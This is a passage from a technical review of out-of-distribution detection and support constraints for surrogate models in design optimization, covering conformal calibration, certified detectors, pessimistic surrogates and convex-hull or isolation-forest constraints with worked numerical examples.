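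Later work on safety monitoring has adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever their origin. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, calls detecting foreign inputs at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation of an image contains the features that its prediction has been shown to rely on. This could catch an image that looks ordinary but lacks those features, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because a model can still misuse features that are present.

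### Detectors that measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that detectors built on a classifier measure whether the classifier is uncertain or its features are unusual, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

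The paper also found that classifiers are often uncertain about ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. Rejecting these familiar photographs is a mistake if the goal is to detect foreign inputs, but the uncertainty is a good reason to reject them if the goal is to avoid wrong labels. Similarly, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI. SNLI poses the same task, so many of the model's answers on the unflagged examples may well be right.

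Some failures count against a detector on either goal. For example, the network has no label for dogs, so every dog it accepts is an error. Using features from a larger network trained on more varied images reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the paper, a classifier trained directly on examples of both ImageNet images and a similar foreign set still had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with features from the largest network. No test based on those features could be expected to do much better on that pair.

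The paper also reports that improving detection can reduce accuracy. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of foreign images made it better at detecting most other foreign images but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. Someone who wants correct predictions on slightly unusual inputs may therefore be better off without this training.

### Materials that are foreign in name only

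Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which models had to predict the properties of a kind of material missing from their training data. For instance, they removed every material containing magnesium, trained on the rest and predicted the formation energies of the magnesium compounds. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test values.

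In one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left a single element out of the training data. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so on 68%. The main failures were on nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. These results show that a model can often be accurate outside its training data, if being within the data means that the element appears there.

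Li and colleagues projected the model's own representation of the materials onto two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data there to see which test materials lay within it. By this measure, 76% of the magnesium compounds were within the data, and the model's R² was much lower on the rest. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds were outside the data. The model's R² was near 0 on those and above 0.9 on the oxygen compounds inside. Most of the tests were easy because a new element can behave much like known ones.

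A larger training set did not improve predictions for materials outside it. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold.

These results support using density, measured in a suitable representation, as a guide to accuracy. Average error tended to fall as density rose, which agrees with the kernel density study of materials described earlier, but density did not track individual errors closely. The evidence is also limited because a two-dimensional projection can distort distances. How accurate a prediction must be also depends on its use. The network systematically overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so it could help to rank those compounds.

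### Predicting the error directly

If accuracy is the goal, one can train a second model to predict the first model's error, without checking whether the input lies within the training data. Accepting only predictions with a low expected error is called selective prediction. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the average error on those inputs. Suppose five predictions have expected errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and actual errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. Accepting all five gives an average error of 0.5. Accepting only those with an expected error of at most 0.3 reduces coverage to 60% and the average error to 0.2.

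A second model trained to predict the first model's errors can work better than a support score. Mehdi and colleagues found this for molecules, using a classifier trained on actual errors. The second model can also learn that some inputs within the data are hard to predict, which a support test doesn't measure.

Meyer and Pebesma combine the two approaches by fitting a curve that converts DI into expected error. Ordinary cross-validation provides few errors at high DI, so they group the training data into clusters and leave out whole clusters. Fewer, larger clusters force the model to predict farther from its data. A user can then limit the map to places where the expected error is acceptable. But the curve can extend only to the largest DI found within the training data.

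Every error predictor has this limit because it also learns from examples. For the straight line in the first section, a second model that reuses the error at the nearest observed design would predict an error of 0.11 at x = 1, where the actual error is 2.5.

A more flexible error model would not remove the difficulty. Two of the curves in the section on ensembles pass through the same three measurements, but one is 0 at x = 1 and the other is 2.4. If the surrogate predicts 0 there, its error is 0 or 2.4, depending on which curve is the true function. Any method that uses only the three measurements must give the same error estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

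When new inputs overlap with the old ones, reweighting known errors can help. If the error at each input stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes from p to q, then

average error under q = average under p of [q(x)/p(x)] · error(x).

This requires p to be positive wherever q is, which may not be enough in high dimensions. Suppose the mean of every coordinate in the 100-dimensional test case shifts by 0.3. A Mahalanobis test that accepts 95% of familiar inputs still accepts about 84% of the new ones, but the weights are so uneven that 50,000 held-out errors provide about as much information as six errors measured on the new inputs.

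To know the model's accuracy in such a region, an engineer has to measure some true values there or assume something about the function. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using DI to decide where to collect the next samples, because new data there would enlarge the area in which the model's accuracy is known.

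## Whether a support test holds when an optimizer searches against it

Researchers usually evaluate a support test on inputs collected before any search. An optimizer generates its own inputs and returns the one with the highest predicted value among those the test accepts. A test that makes few mistakes on the collected inputs can therefore fail on the one input the optimizer returns.

### How a search finds rare mistakes

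Suppose a test accepts 0.1% of bad designs, and a search tries 10,000 bad designs. About ten will pass, and the chance that none pass is about 1 in 22,000. If the test also accepts 1,000 sound designs, then 99% of the accepted designs are sound. But if the surrogate predicts at most 1 for the sound designs and 2.5 for one of the bad ones, the optimizer returns a bad design.

A fixed test set cannot rule out that an optimizer will find foreign inputs that pass the test. If a test rejects all of 10,000 randomly drawn foreign inputs, we can be 95% confident only that it accepts fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs. A search through 10 million of them might find up to 3,000 that pass. A gradient search may need far fewer tries, because it moves towards high predictions instead of sampling at random.

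In the 100-dimensional test case, a validity domain can include inputs with much larger errors than familiar draws have. Suppose the surrogate's error is 0.1 times an input's position along one direction, so its standard deviation on familiar draws is 0.1. The Mahalanobis test accepts everything within 11.15 units of the origin, including the point 11.15 units out along that direction, where the error is 1.1. Fewer than one familiar draw in 10^28 has an error that large. In one dimension, a test that accepts 95% of familiar draws would limit the error to 0.2.

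The training data are distributed the same way in every direction, so a distance test gives no basis for distinguishing this point from any other at the same radius. How close an optimizer gets to it depends on how much the true value varies. If the true value hardly varies, the error determines where the search goes.

### Why a calibrated threshold loses its guarantee

A conformal threshold relies on exchangeability, which makes a new familiar input equally likely to take any rank among the held-out points. An optimizer's output isn't exchangeable with those points, because the optimizer picks the input for its high prediction, and the threshold often determines where the search stops.

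A small departure from exchangeability lowers coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the new inputs come from a distribution within total variation distance ρ of the old one, coverage falls by at most ρ. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But if an optimizer always returns the same design, the distribution of its outputs is at distance 1 from any continuous distribution, so the theorem guarantees no coverage.

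*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how complete the failure can be. A design consists of two numbers u and v between 0 and 1, and is feasible if u + v is at most 1. The surrogate requires only that v be at most 1, so its error is u. Over random designs, u is uniformly distributed, so a safety margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of them. With this margin, the solver accepts designs with v up to 0.1.

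Only 5% of the random designs that the solver accepts are infeasible. But suppose the objective favors high v in every problem and high u in a share p of them. The solver then returns v = 0.1 in every problem, with u = 1 (infeasible) in that share and u = 0 (feasible) in the rest. The failure rate is p, which can be anything up to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% makes each violation smaller but leaves the failure rate at p.

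In their experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the designs that the optimizer returned.

### Detectors under deliberate search

Security researchers test the extreme case, in which someone searches for inputs that a detector will wrongly accept. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a new detector and tests it this way on four image classifiers, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images. When the search targeted only the classifier, 16–77% of the resulting images were both misclassified and undetected. When the search also targeted the detector, the figure rose to 86–99%. At least 99% of the images found this way also passed several other common detectors, although the search had not targeted them.

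An engineer's optimizer is not designed to evade the test, so these figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary design work. But if the test is a constraint, the optimizer searches for the highest prediction that passes, and it will return a design whose predicted performance is too high if the test accepts one.

### A sensor layout that failed in simulation

In *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while placing 15 hydrogen sensors in an underground car park. They simulated 180 leaks and scored each layout by how many leaks it detected, how quickly, and how well it covered the floor. A regular grid scored 0.782. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best layouts found so far, reached 0.826 but needed more than 11,000 evaluations against the simulated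 leaks.

To save time, Wang and colleagues fitted a neural network to 800 layouts from the genetic algorithm's history. Its R² on held-out layouts was between 0.83 and 0.87. In preliminary runs, unrestricted gradient ascent on this surrogate led to a layout that scored 0.11 lower in simulation than the surrogate predicted. This gap is 2.5 times the difference between the regular grid and the best layout, and they call the result "effectively useless".

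They then started most searches from layouts that had already scored well and added a penalty for moving more than 5 metres from the start. With this penalty and some other changes, the gap shrank to 0.017, with the opposite sign. The final layout scored 0.8165 and detected 172 of the 180 leaks, one fewer than the genetic algorithm's layout. The effect of the penalty alone is hard to judge, partly because its weight is 0.05 in the main text and 0.5 in the supplement.

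### A constraint or a penalty

A hard constraint forbids every input outside the validity domain. A penalty allows such inputs but lowers their predicted value, so a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty. For example, the data for the straight line in the first section end at x = 0.4, and beyond that point we can subtract a penalty of λ(x − 0.4)² from the prediction.

| Rule | Design returned | Prediction | True value |
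|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 4 | 0.70 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| Penalty, λ = 12 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 120 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Constraint, x ≤ 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With λ = 12, the penalty happens to return the best possible design, which the constraint excludes. But the engineer has no data beyond 0.4 and so cannot know that 12 is the right weight. If the surrogate were ten times as steep, the same weight would let the optimizer go all the way to x = 1. If its prediction grew faster than the square of the distance, no fixed weight would stop an otherwise unlimited search from moving ever farther from the data. The sensor surrogate avoids this problem because its outputs are bounded, so beyond some distance the penalty always exceeds any gain in the prediction.

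A constraint applies no matter how large the predicted gain is. An exact solver can even prove, up to numerical tolerance, that its answer lies in the validity domain. That proof concerns only the training inputs and the chosen test, so it does not show that the surrogate is right there. For example, the centre of the ring in an earlier section provably lies in the convex hull, but a surrogate that fits the training data perfectly can still be wrong at the centre.

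The optimizer also tends to return a point on the edge of the domain, as in the last row of the table. If the prediction is still rising at the edge, the search stops at one of the accepted inputs least like the training data.

### Detectors with certified bounds

Searching for a detector's mistakes can reveal weaknesses but can't prove there are none, because a better search might find more. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) therefore calculate an upper limit on a classifier's confidence across a neighbourhood of an input. If that limit is low, no search within the neighbourhood can find an input on which the classifier is confident.

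Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for each number in the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.01. Its highest value, from the highest a and the lowest b, is 2(0.51) − 3(0.39) + 1 = 0.85. Its lowest value is 0.75. Applying the same rule layer by layer gives a limit on the final confidence. The limit can be loose because the method treats the ranges as independent. If two units both output a, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.02 to 0.02. They therefore train the network to make the limit low around a large collection of foreign images.

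The method worked very well for a network trained on house numbers. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs, and its accuracy on house numbers was 96.3%. The task was harder for networks trained on photographs, and the need for tight limits restricted the network to a fairly shallow design.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction by combining an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that estimates the probability p that an input is familiar. For K classes, the combined probability of a class is

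p · (classifier's probability) + (1 − p)/K.

With ten classes and p at most 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. The table compares three detectors trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the foreign images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

| Detector | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC after search | Guaranteed AUROC |
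|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to be uncertain on foreign images, no certificate | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | none |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, retrained | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| Meinke and colleagues | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The new detector loses almost no accuracy, but its guarantee is only slightly better than chance. The worst-case AUROC lies somewhere between the last two columns, so the retrained detector may be the more robust of the two certified detectors. Both need a suitable collection of foreign images for training. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method at the time gave a useful bound on the worst-case false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, the measure that matters to someone using a fixed threshold.

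The greater problem with an optimizer is that the certified neighbourhood is so small. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 0.01 moves an image a Euclidean distance of only 0.55, whereas two CIFAR-10 images are on average about 19 apart. An optimizer can move much farther than 0.55 because, unlike an attacker who wants an invisible change, it doesn't have to stay close to the original image. The certificate covers only the neighbourhoods of particular out-of-distribution images, so the test may still accept bad inputs elsewhere.

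Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection within a Euclidean ball around an input, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Their method works with any network and needs no extra training. Averaged over all their detection measures, it improved on earlier approaches by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. The certificate still covers only the neighbourhood of a given input.

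### Surrogates that are pessimistic away from the data

Instead of restricting the search, an engineer can train the surrogate to predict low values where the search is likely to go. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by running the optimizer during training. They start from designs in the dataset, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and then train it to minimise

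½ · (mean squared error) + α · (mean prediction at the designs found − mean prediction at the training designs).

The added term lowers predictions where the search ends and raises them at the training designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the surrogate's predictions.

This method requires a flexible surrogate. If we apply it to the straight line and every search ends at x = 1, the slope of the best line is 2.4 − 60α. At α = 0.04 the slope is zero, so the line predicts 0.59 everywhere. This is still too high at x = 1, where the true value is 0, and the line no longer distinguishes between designs within the data. A neural network can bend downwards outside the data and still fit the measurements inside. Even with a neural network, the search can't leave the training designs if α is too large, and the surrogate remains overconfident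 if α is too small.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction over the designs found by the search is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function has a limited slope and relies on a simplified theory of how neural networks train. Because the result covers only the average, the model can still overestimate one design if it underestimates others. An optimizer that picks the highest prediction favours the overestimated design.

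Trabucco and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of design problems with fixed datasets. One task is to choose 60 numbers that describe the body of a simulated robot called Ant. The best of its 25,009 training designs scored 0.565, while plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate reached 0.293. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble raised this to 0.479, still below the best training design. Trabucco and colleagues report that only their method beat the best training design on all seven tasks. Their method's normalised average score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best method and 0.750 for plain ascent.

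Pessimism did not help on every task. On a task to design short DNA sequences, plain ascent scored 0.977 and the pessimistic surrogate 0.945, a difference of about one standard deviation. Each score is the best true value among 128 proposed designs, so someone who can build only one design should expect a lower value.

### Conformal intervals for designed inputs

Another approach lets the model choose the input and corrects the uncertainty interval for that choice. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift, meaning that the training data determine which designs the model proposes, but the relationship between a design and its true value stays the same.

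The correction weights each known error and the new design by the density ratio from the previous section, using the distribution of designs the procedure produces as the new distribution. The interval must then be wide enough to cover the chosen share of the total weight.

Suppose there are 99 held-out designs, each with weight 1, and we want 90% coverage. If the new design also has weight 1, the interval extends as far as the 90th smallest held-out error. If its weight is 11, the interval extends to the largest held-out error. Above 11, the new design has more than 10% of the total weight, and since its error is unknown, the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval is correct when there is too little data about a design, but it doesn't help the engineer choose one.

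Fannjiang and colleagues draw designs in their protein experiments with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness), with λ up to 6. If the 99 held-out proteins all had the same predicted brightness, a protein with a prediction 0.4 higher than theirs would reach weight 11 at λ = 6. Measured brightness in one of the two datasets runs from about 0.09 to 1.6, so an increase of 0.4 is not extreme. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose a λ that balances high predictions against uncertainty.

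Holding out data for calibration keeps the calculation simple. If the same data train the model and calibrate the interval, each weight has to reflect how the design procedure would have changed with a different training set. In general, this requires fitting a new model for every training point and every candidate value of the outcome. Ridge regression and Gaussian processes need only one fit per training point, plus one more.

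The guarantee is an average over datasets and designs, so it does not apply to one particular design. It covers only a single random draw from the design procedure. If the engineer draws 1,000 designs and keeps the one with the highest prediction, she has changed the procedure and needs new weights.

The correction also requires that the original source could have produced any design the procedure can propose. An optimizer often violates this condition. Thind and colleagues prove that when a learned constraint stops the search, the returned designs lie on a boundary that has zero probability under the original source, so the density ratio does not exist. In two of their chemical engineering problems, 64% and 70% of the returned designs lay on such a boundary.

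Repeated rounds of design and measurement add a further difficulty, because each round's data depend on all the earlier rounds. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended weighted conformal prediction to several rounds, but that the weights do not explicitly account for this dependence.

### Calibrating on what the optimizer returns

Thind and colleagues avoid density ratios by calibrating on the optimizer's own answers. Their method is for a surrogate that will be used on many problems with different prices or demands. They draw a sample of such problems, solve each one with the surrogate, and check in a simulator whether the returned design is feasible. They certify a safety margin only if they can conclude from these checks, at a chosen confidence level, that the failure rate is below a target.

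For a margin fixed in advance, checking only 59 returned designs and finding no failures is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. In the experiments, every certified margin met its target on new problems. The guarantee covers only problems from the same distribution as the sample, and it limits the overall failure rate, so any one design can still fail.

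These checks need true values at the points where the optimizer ends up, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset does not have. An engineer who can run a simulator only a few times can at least check the final design, as Wang and colleagues did with their sensor layout.

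## Support constraints in optimization with embedded learned models

An engineer who cannot measure new designs has to rely on a constraint to keep the search near the data. Operations researchers, who call the general method constraint learning, have compared several such constraints. In many of their experiments they know the true function, so they can check the solver's solutions against it.

### A trained model as a set of equations

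In constraint learning, a trained model ĥ stands in for a quantity that nobody can write as a formula. A typical problem is to

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, y = ĥ(x), y ≥ t,

where f and g are known, y is the predicted outcome and t is the level it has to reach. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, plan food aid this way. The design x includes the amounts of 25 foods in a daily ration, f is the cost, g contains the nutritional requirements, and y is the predicted palatability of the ration. The objective can also be a prediction, like the critics' score in the wine example.

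The solver needs y = ĥ(x) in a form it can handle, usually linear inequalities with some variables that must be 0 or 1. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs v = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. With a 0–1 variable z and a constant M larger than a can ever be in size, the unit becomes

v ≥ 0, v ≥ a, v ≤ Mz, v ≤ a + M(1 − z).

If a = 3, setting z = 0 would require v to be at most 0 and at least 3, so z must be 1 and v must be 3. If a = −3, the same reasoning gives z = 0 and v = 0. Each leaf of a decision tree gets a 0–1 variable. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and x must satisfy the inequalities on the path to the corresponding leaf. A random forest averages many such trees.

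An exact solver divides the search space into parts and discards a part only after proving that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. Given enough time, it finds the surrogate's global optimum, even if the surrogate's prediction there is wrong. Gradient ascent may stop at a local peak before it reaches the surrogate's largest errors.

Shi and colleagues distinguish two problems with the optimal wine, which combined high acidity with high pH. It may be impossible to make, and even if it could be made, its predicted score would be unreliable because the training data contained no similar wines. A producer who knows some chemistry could forbid this combination. But other relationships may be nonlinear or unknown, and checking variables in pairs misses those that involve three or more. A support constraint captures such relationships from the data.

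### Two meanings of "trust region"

In nonlinear optimization, a trust region is usually a ball around the current point where a simple local model approximates the function. After each step, the algorithm evaluates the true function and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. It enlarges the ball if the prediction was good and shrinks it if not. The local model becomes more accurate as the ball shrinks.

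Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, point out that this is impossible with a fixed dataset, because the algorithm cannot evaluate the unknown function at new points. In constraint learning, the trust region is the region the recorded data support, and the algorithm cannot discover during the search that it was too large. Zhu and Burer prefer the term "validity domain" to avoid the confusion.

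### One weight for every data point

To impose the convex hull, we add the equations of the membership test to the problem:

x = Σ wⱼxⱼ, Σ wⱼ = 1, wⱼ ≥ 0.

The solver now solves for the design x and the weights together. These conditions are linear, so most solvers can handle them, but every data point adds a weight. Maragno and colleagues had 121,589 simulated rations, so the hull adds 121,589 weights to a problem with 25 foods.

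A simulator assigned each ration its true palatability, from 0 for inedible to 1 for perfect, so the solver's answers could be checked. The optimization problem required a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 and was solved for 100 different sets of food costs. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Model | In validation | At the optimum, no hull | At the optimum, with hull |
|---|---|---|---|
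| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Support vector machine | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Without the hull, the boosted trees had a typical error of about 0.5, half the scale. Since the cheapest ration often only just meets the requirement, many of these rations were probably close to inedible. Adding the hull brought the errors of most models near their validation levels, but raised the average solving time for boosted trees from half a second to a minute.

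Column selection reduces this computation. It solves the problem with a few data points, adds an omitted point that would improve the solution, and repeats until no such point remains. Suppose the current points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the aim is to maximise the sum of the coordinates. The best sum is 4. Adding (3, 3) raises it to 6, while (1, 1) would not help and is never added. If there are other constraints, the solver's multipliers for them determine which weighted sum of the coordinates to check. Maragno and colleagues prove that every point added is a corner of the full hull, and in their synthetic experiments the solving time hardly grew with the size of the dataset. But most embedded models need 0–1 variables, which require building the procedure into the solver's search.

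For such problems, they divide the data into clusters, solve a separate problem over each cluster's hull in parallel, and keep the best answer. With boosted trees and 50 clusters, this cut the solving time by 89.2% and raised the cost by less than 0.25% on average. Using separate hulls also excludes mixtures of rations from different clusters. This helps if the space between clusters is empty, but a clustering algorithm can also split a single dense region.

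### Enlarging the hull

Maragno and colleagues worried that the hull might be too strict in high dimensions, and cite the finding by Balestriero and colleagues that accurate models usually predict outside it. They therefore allow the design to differ from a weighted average of the data by a vector s of length at most ε:

x + s = Σ wⱼxⱼ, ‖s‖ ≤ ε.

The paper describes the result as balls around the data points, but the formula extends the whole hull outwards, so it still covers the same holes. As ε increased from 0 to 0.8, the rations became cheaper, but their true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 only up to an ε of about 0.25. Finding that limit required the simulator, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset does not have.

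They also tried a constraint based on agreement between models. They trained 25 decision trees on different resamples of 1,000 rations and required a chosen share of the trees to predict a palatability of at least 0.5. Requiring this of all the trees instead of half raised the true palatability by 11.3% and the cost by 2.5%.

Their other application, the design of chemotherapy for stomach cancer, has 84 variables, three for each of 28 drugs: whether patients receive it, its average daily dose and its highest single dose. That seems like a lot for a hull built from 320 groups of patients in past trials, but the yes-or-no variables simplify the problem. An average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only if all the numbers averaged are the same, so every past treatment with a positive weight must use the same drugs as the new one. The solver can therefore propose only combinations that doctors have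 already tried, at doses that are averages of earlier doses. Each combination has at most three drugs, so at most six dose variables remain.

Maragno and colleagues estimate that their treatments would raise average survival from 10.9 to 12.1 months. This estimate comes from other models trained on the same trials, and those models may share the surrogate's errors. Nobody knows the true outcomes of treatments that no patient received.

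### One-class machines inside a solver

When persistent homology reveals holes or separate clusters in the data, Schweidtmann and colleagues replace the convex hull with a one-class support vector machine. Its score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the support vectors.

This constraint is much harder for a solver than the hull. The accepted region can be curved or in several pieces, so a search that finds the best point in one piece may miss a better point in another. Proving that a solution is globally optimal requires bounding the sum of bumps over whole regions of the space.

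An obvious formulation adds two variables for each support vector, one for its distance from the design and one for the value of its kernel at the design, so 50 support vectors add 100 variables. Schweidtmann and colleagues instead calculate these quantities inside the solver's bounding procedure, so the solver divides the search space only along the original design variables. They report that this was more than 3,000 times faster than the usual formulations, and they applied it to controlling a sulfur recovery unit.

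### Comparing the constraints on known functions

Shi and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of support constraints they knew of. For each of seven standard test functions with between two and ten inputs, they generated ten datasets of 1,000 noisy measurements, each from a Gaussian with a different random covariance matrix. They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on 70% of each dataset, then minimised the prediction of each of the 210 resulting models under several constraints.

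The table compares the results with those of a search limited only to the range of the data. The third column gives the average reduction in prediction error at the returned design. The last column gives the share of the gap that each constraint closed between the true value of the unconstrained result and the best possible true value.

| Constraint | What the solver receives | Reduction in error | Gap closed |
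|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | a 0–1 variable per leaf, with shallow leaves forbidden | 81.6% | 73.0% |
| One-class machine | a nonlinear inequality with a term per support vector | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | distances and 0–1 variables for the data points | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | one quadratic inequality | 52.4% | 46.2% |
| Convex hull | a weight per data point | 49.9% | 43.9% |
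| Principal components | one quadratic inequality | 23.3% | 21.3% |

The isolation forest gave a better design than the unconstrained search in 194 of the 210 problems. On a function with four inputs, the solver finished most problems in less than two seconds with the isolation forest or any other constraint except the one-class machine. With linear regression, the one-class machine took nearly the full hour allowed on all ten problems, and the solver proved its answer optimal on only two. A faster version, which checks the constraint only at candidate solutions, reached similar accuracy but doesn't guarantee an optimum.

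The ranking depends heavily on how the data were generated. Each Gaussian was centred on the function's true minimum, so a method could have found the minimum by returning the mean of the data, without using the model. On one function, the isolation forest lowered the average true value found with the linear regressions from 3,941 to 47, where the best possible value is 0, even though the regressions explained almost none of the variation in held-out data. The forest probably did so mostly by keeping the search near the centre of the data.

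The constraints also differed in strictness and in the information they used. Shi and colleagues set the Mahalanobis threshold to accept 95% of Gaussian draws, but based the forest's threshold on the typical depth of the training points. A tighter region around the centre would do better here whatever its shape. The nearest-neighbour constraint used only the 10% of training points with the best measured values, so it also directed the search towards good designs.

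A stricter test compares the designs with the training point that had the best measurement, which an engineer could reuse without any model. Averaged over the ten datasets, the isolation forest found a better design than this point in 12 of the 21 combinations of function and model, while the hull did so in only four. The hull never succeeded with linear regression because a linear prediction over a hull is always lowest at a corner, so the solver returns the training point with the lowest prediction.

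In a second experiment, they generated 1,500 points per dataset and removed those near the true minimum. The best remaining training points were much worse, and solutions found with the isolation forest constraint now beat them in 17 of the 21 combinations, compared with seven for the hull. But the true minimum was still at the centre of the data, inside the hole left by the removed points. A constraint that detected the hole would have excluded the minimum, so the experiment favours constraints that don't detect it.

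### A hull over inputs and outputs

Zhu and Burer add the measured output to each data point before taking the convex hull. If the surrogate predicts the objective, the solver may return a design x only if the pair (x, ĥ(x)) lies in the hull of the recorded pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ). The same weights must therefore produce x from the xⱼ and ĥ(x) from the yⱼ.

A proposition about the true function f motivates this constraint. Minimising f is equivalent to finding the lowest output in the convex hull of all pairs (x, f(x)), because an average of true values can't be lower than the lowest of them. With a finite dataset, no prediction in the hull of the recorded pairs can be lower than the lowest recorded value. This prevents the large false gains that an unconstrained solver finds.

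The straight line from the first section shows the effect. The ordinary hull lets the search go to x = 0.4, where the line predicts 1.07 and the true value is 0.96. With many exact measurements, the extended hull is the area between the true curve and the straight line joining its two ends. The prediction leaves this area where it crosses the curve, at about x = 0.315. The prediction and the true value are both 0.86 there, so the error is zero, but the design is worse than the one from the ordinary hull, which has a true value of 0.96.

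The earlier error bound for hull membership also becomes stronger. That bound limited the distance between the true value at x and a weighted average of known values. If the measurements are exact, the extended hull forces the prediction to equal such an average, so

|f(x) − ĥ(x)| ≤ (L/2) Σ wⱼ‖xⱼ − x‖².

The surrogate's own curvature no longer matters, but the distances still do, so the surrogate that was wrong by L/2 at the centre of the ring also satisfies this constraint.

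Zhu and Burer tested the method on the same seven functions in 37,800 experiments, varying the model, the noise, the number of points and the sampling. In half of them, they drew points uniformly over each function's range, without deliberately centring the data on the minimum. The table gives the median prediction error for this half, relative to a search limited only by a box around the data.

| Function | Inputs | Hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
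|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 2 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Peaks | 2 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Griewank | 4 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Powell | 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Quintic | 5 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Qing | 8 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Rastrigin | 10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The extended hull had the lowest error on all but one of the seven functions. The isolation forest did worse than the ordinary hull on four of them, and on five when the data were Gaussian, which contradicts the earlier ranking. Two likely reasons are that the coordinates in these datasets were independent, so the forest had no correlation to use, and that most of the models here were much more accurate. The forest compared better on mean error than on median error, which suggests that it prevents some very large errors without improving the typical result.

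The forest was also slow here. With neural networks, its median solving time was 24 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for the hull and 0.39 seconds for the extended hull, and it took a further 40 seconds to set up.

A smaller prediction error does not always mean a better design. In one problem with ten inputs, the solver minimised a known linear function, and a learned constraint was meant to keep the solution inside a ball. The extended hull, built only from points measured as feasible, reduced the median violation of the true constraint to zero. But the objective value it reached was 1.22 times as far from the true optimum as the box's, compared with 0.14 times for the ordinary hull.

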